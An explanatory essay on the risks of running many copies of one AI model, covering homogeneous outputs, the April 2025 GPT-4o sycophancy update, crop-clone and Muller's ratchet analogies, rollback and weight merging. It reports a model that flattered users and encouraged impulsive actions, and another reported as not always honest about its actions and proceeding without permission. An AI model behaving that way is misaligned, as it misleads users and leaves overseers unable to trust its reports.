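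Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared ignorance, because when dozens of models are tested, some will guess correctly. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. Each question was answered correctly by at least one model when options were given, but all the models failed on the same ten questions without them. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2 per cent.

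### Fewer ideas

Sameness also limits a search for new ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each language model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meanings, with 1 as the maximum similarity. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

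Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar by this measure. They found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. The lower scores between different models therefore show little or no shared thinking. Answers in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did, so some effect remained. In a new test of 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither study has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison.

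The evidence that a single model repeats itself is stronger than the evidence that different models think alike. A company that asks a thousand copies of a model for a research idea will probably get far fewer than a thousand distinct ideas.

### One bad update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though they didn't all use the faulty version.

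Pooled experience was part of the cause. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

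A shared model doesn't necessarily cause more harm on average. Suppose each new model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault. If a thousand hospitals use a thousand independently built models, about ten hospitals will have a faulty one. If they all use the same model, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them have the fault and a 99 per cent chance that none does. The expected number is ten either way, but patients can go elsewhere if only ten hospitals are affected. But a single model can get all the testing that would have been divided among the thousand. If that halves the chance of a fault, it halves the average harm too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical study of decisions such as hiring and lending, also finds that using one algorithm everywhere is less of a problem than critics suppose. The case for variety is strongest where a total failure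 would be much worse than many separate failures.

### Clones in farming and evolution

A trick that fools one copy of a model is likely to work on the others, just as a parasite that overcomes one plant's defences can overcome those of all its clones. Irish farmers in the 1840s depended heavily on the Lumper potato, which they grew from pieces of tuber, so the plants were clones. Blight arrived in 1845 and destroyed the crop in several of the following years. About a million people died, though poverty and government policy also contributed. In the twentieth century, a soil fungus ruined plantations of the Gros Michel banana, and exporters replaced it with the Cavendish, another clone. A newer strain of the fungus now attacks the Cavendish.

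Clones can also accumulate harmful mutations over many generations. In a line that reproduces without sex, offspring inherit all their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes acquire new ones. Suppose the healthiest members of a small population carry three such mutations. If they all happen to die without offspring, the healthiest that remain carry four, and the line will almost never get back to three. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Sex counteracts it through recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes. If each parent carries a different harmful mutation, some of their children can inherit neither. Recombination can also bring together useful mutations that arose in different families, and it makes the population more varied, which makes it harder for parasites to exploit.

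Digital copies mostly avoid the ratchet, because copying adds no errors and developers can keep every old version. A similar problem could still arise through retraining. If each version is trained from the previous one, faults that the tests miss can build up, and reverting to a version without them also discards whatever the model has learned since.

Merging two branches of a model is only partly like recombination. A parent normally passes on a version of a gene either whole or not at all, whereas averaging weights dilutes the good and bad changes in both branches. As with genes, changes that work well separately can work badly together. OpenAI tested many adjustments separately before combining them in the April update, and it concluded that changes that each looked beneficial may have together caused the flattery. Natural selection removes many bad combinations of genes, but a developer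 has to find bad combinations of changes by testing.

### Rolling back and branching out

A developer can repair a model far faster than farmers can replace a crop. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within days of the release, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version for everyone. A developer can also cancel a faulty model before release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due the following month. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued without asking permission.

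Rollback works only after someone notices the fault. Flattery was obvious within a weekend, but a rare error in medical advice could go unnoticed for months. Restoring the old weights doesn't reverse what people or agents did in the meantime, and a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded. The older version may also have a milder form of the same fault. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

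Developers can also make copies differ, most simply by giving them different instructions, but this has had limited success. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for unusual metaphors reduced the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but didn't clearly increase the number of ideas. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave instances of one model different roles in a team, such as reviewing code for security or for readability. As the agents exchanged comments, their scores converged. The coding teams produced fewer security flaws overall, but some kinds became more common. In a hiring test, one biased agent's influence on the others persisted after the researchers removed it. Drawing new random samples and using teams of different models didn't solve these problems.

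Some of the loss comes from discussion. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups of agents with the same agents working alone and found that the groups ended up more extreme. Collecting each agent's verdict before discussion would avoid this, but the agents would still share any errors that came from their weights.

Training branches of a model on different material changes their weights, so it could produce more varied judgments. But it also makes the branches harder to merge, because larger changes are more likely to interfere with one another. Models that started from different random weights would probably be even more independent, but simply averaging their weights would almost certainly fail.

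Even a perfect merge would remove the differences between branches. Suppose one branch wrongly classifies a drug as safe, while another correctly classifies it as unsafe. As long as they stay separate, the developer can notice the disagreement and investigate. After they merge and both adopt the result, they give the same answer, so if it is wrong, comparing them won't reveal the error.

A developer could merge most branches and keep one apart as a checker. The merged model would keep learning from the other branches while the checker fell behind, until it lacked the knowledge to catch errors. The checker could catch up by imitating the merged model, but it might also pick up that model's mistakes. Training it on the original material instead would make its errors more independent, but would repeat the learning that sharing weights allows the developer to do only once.
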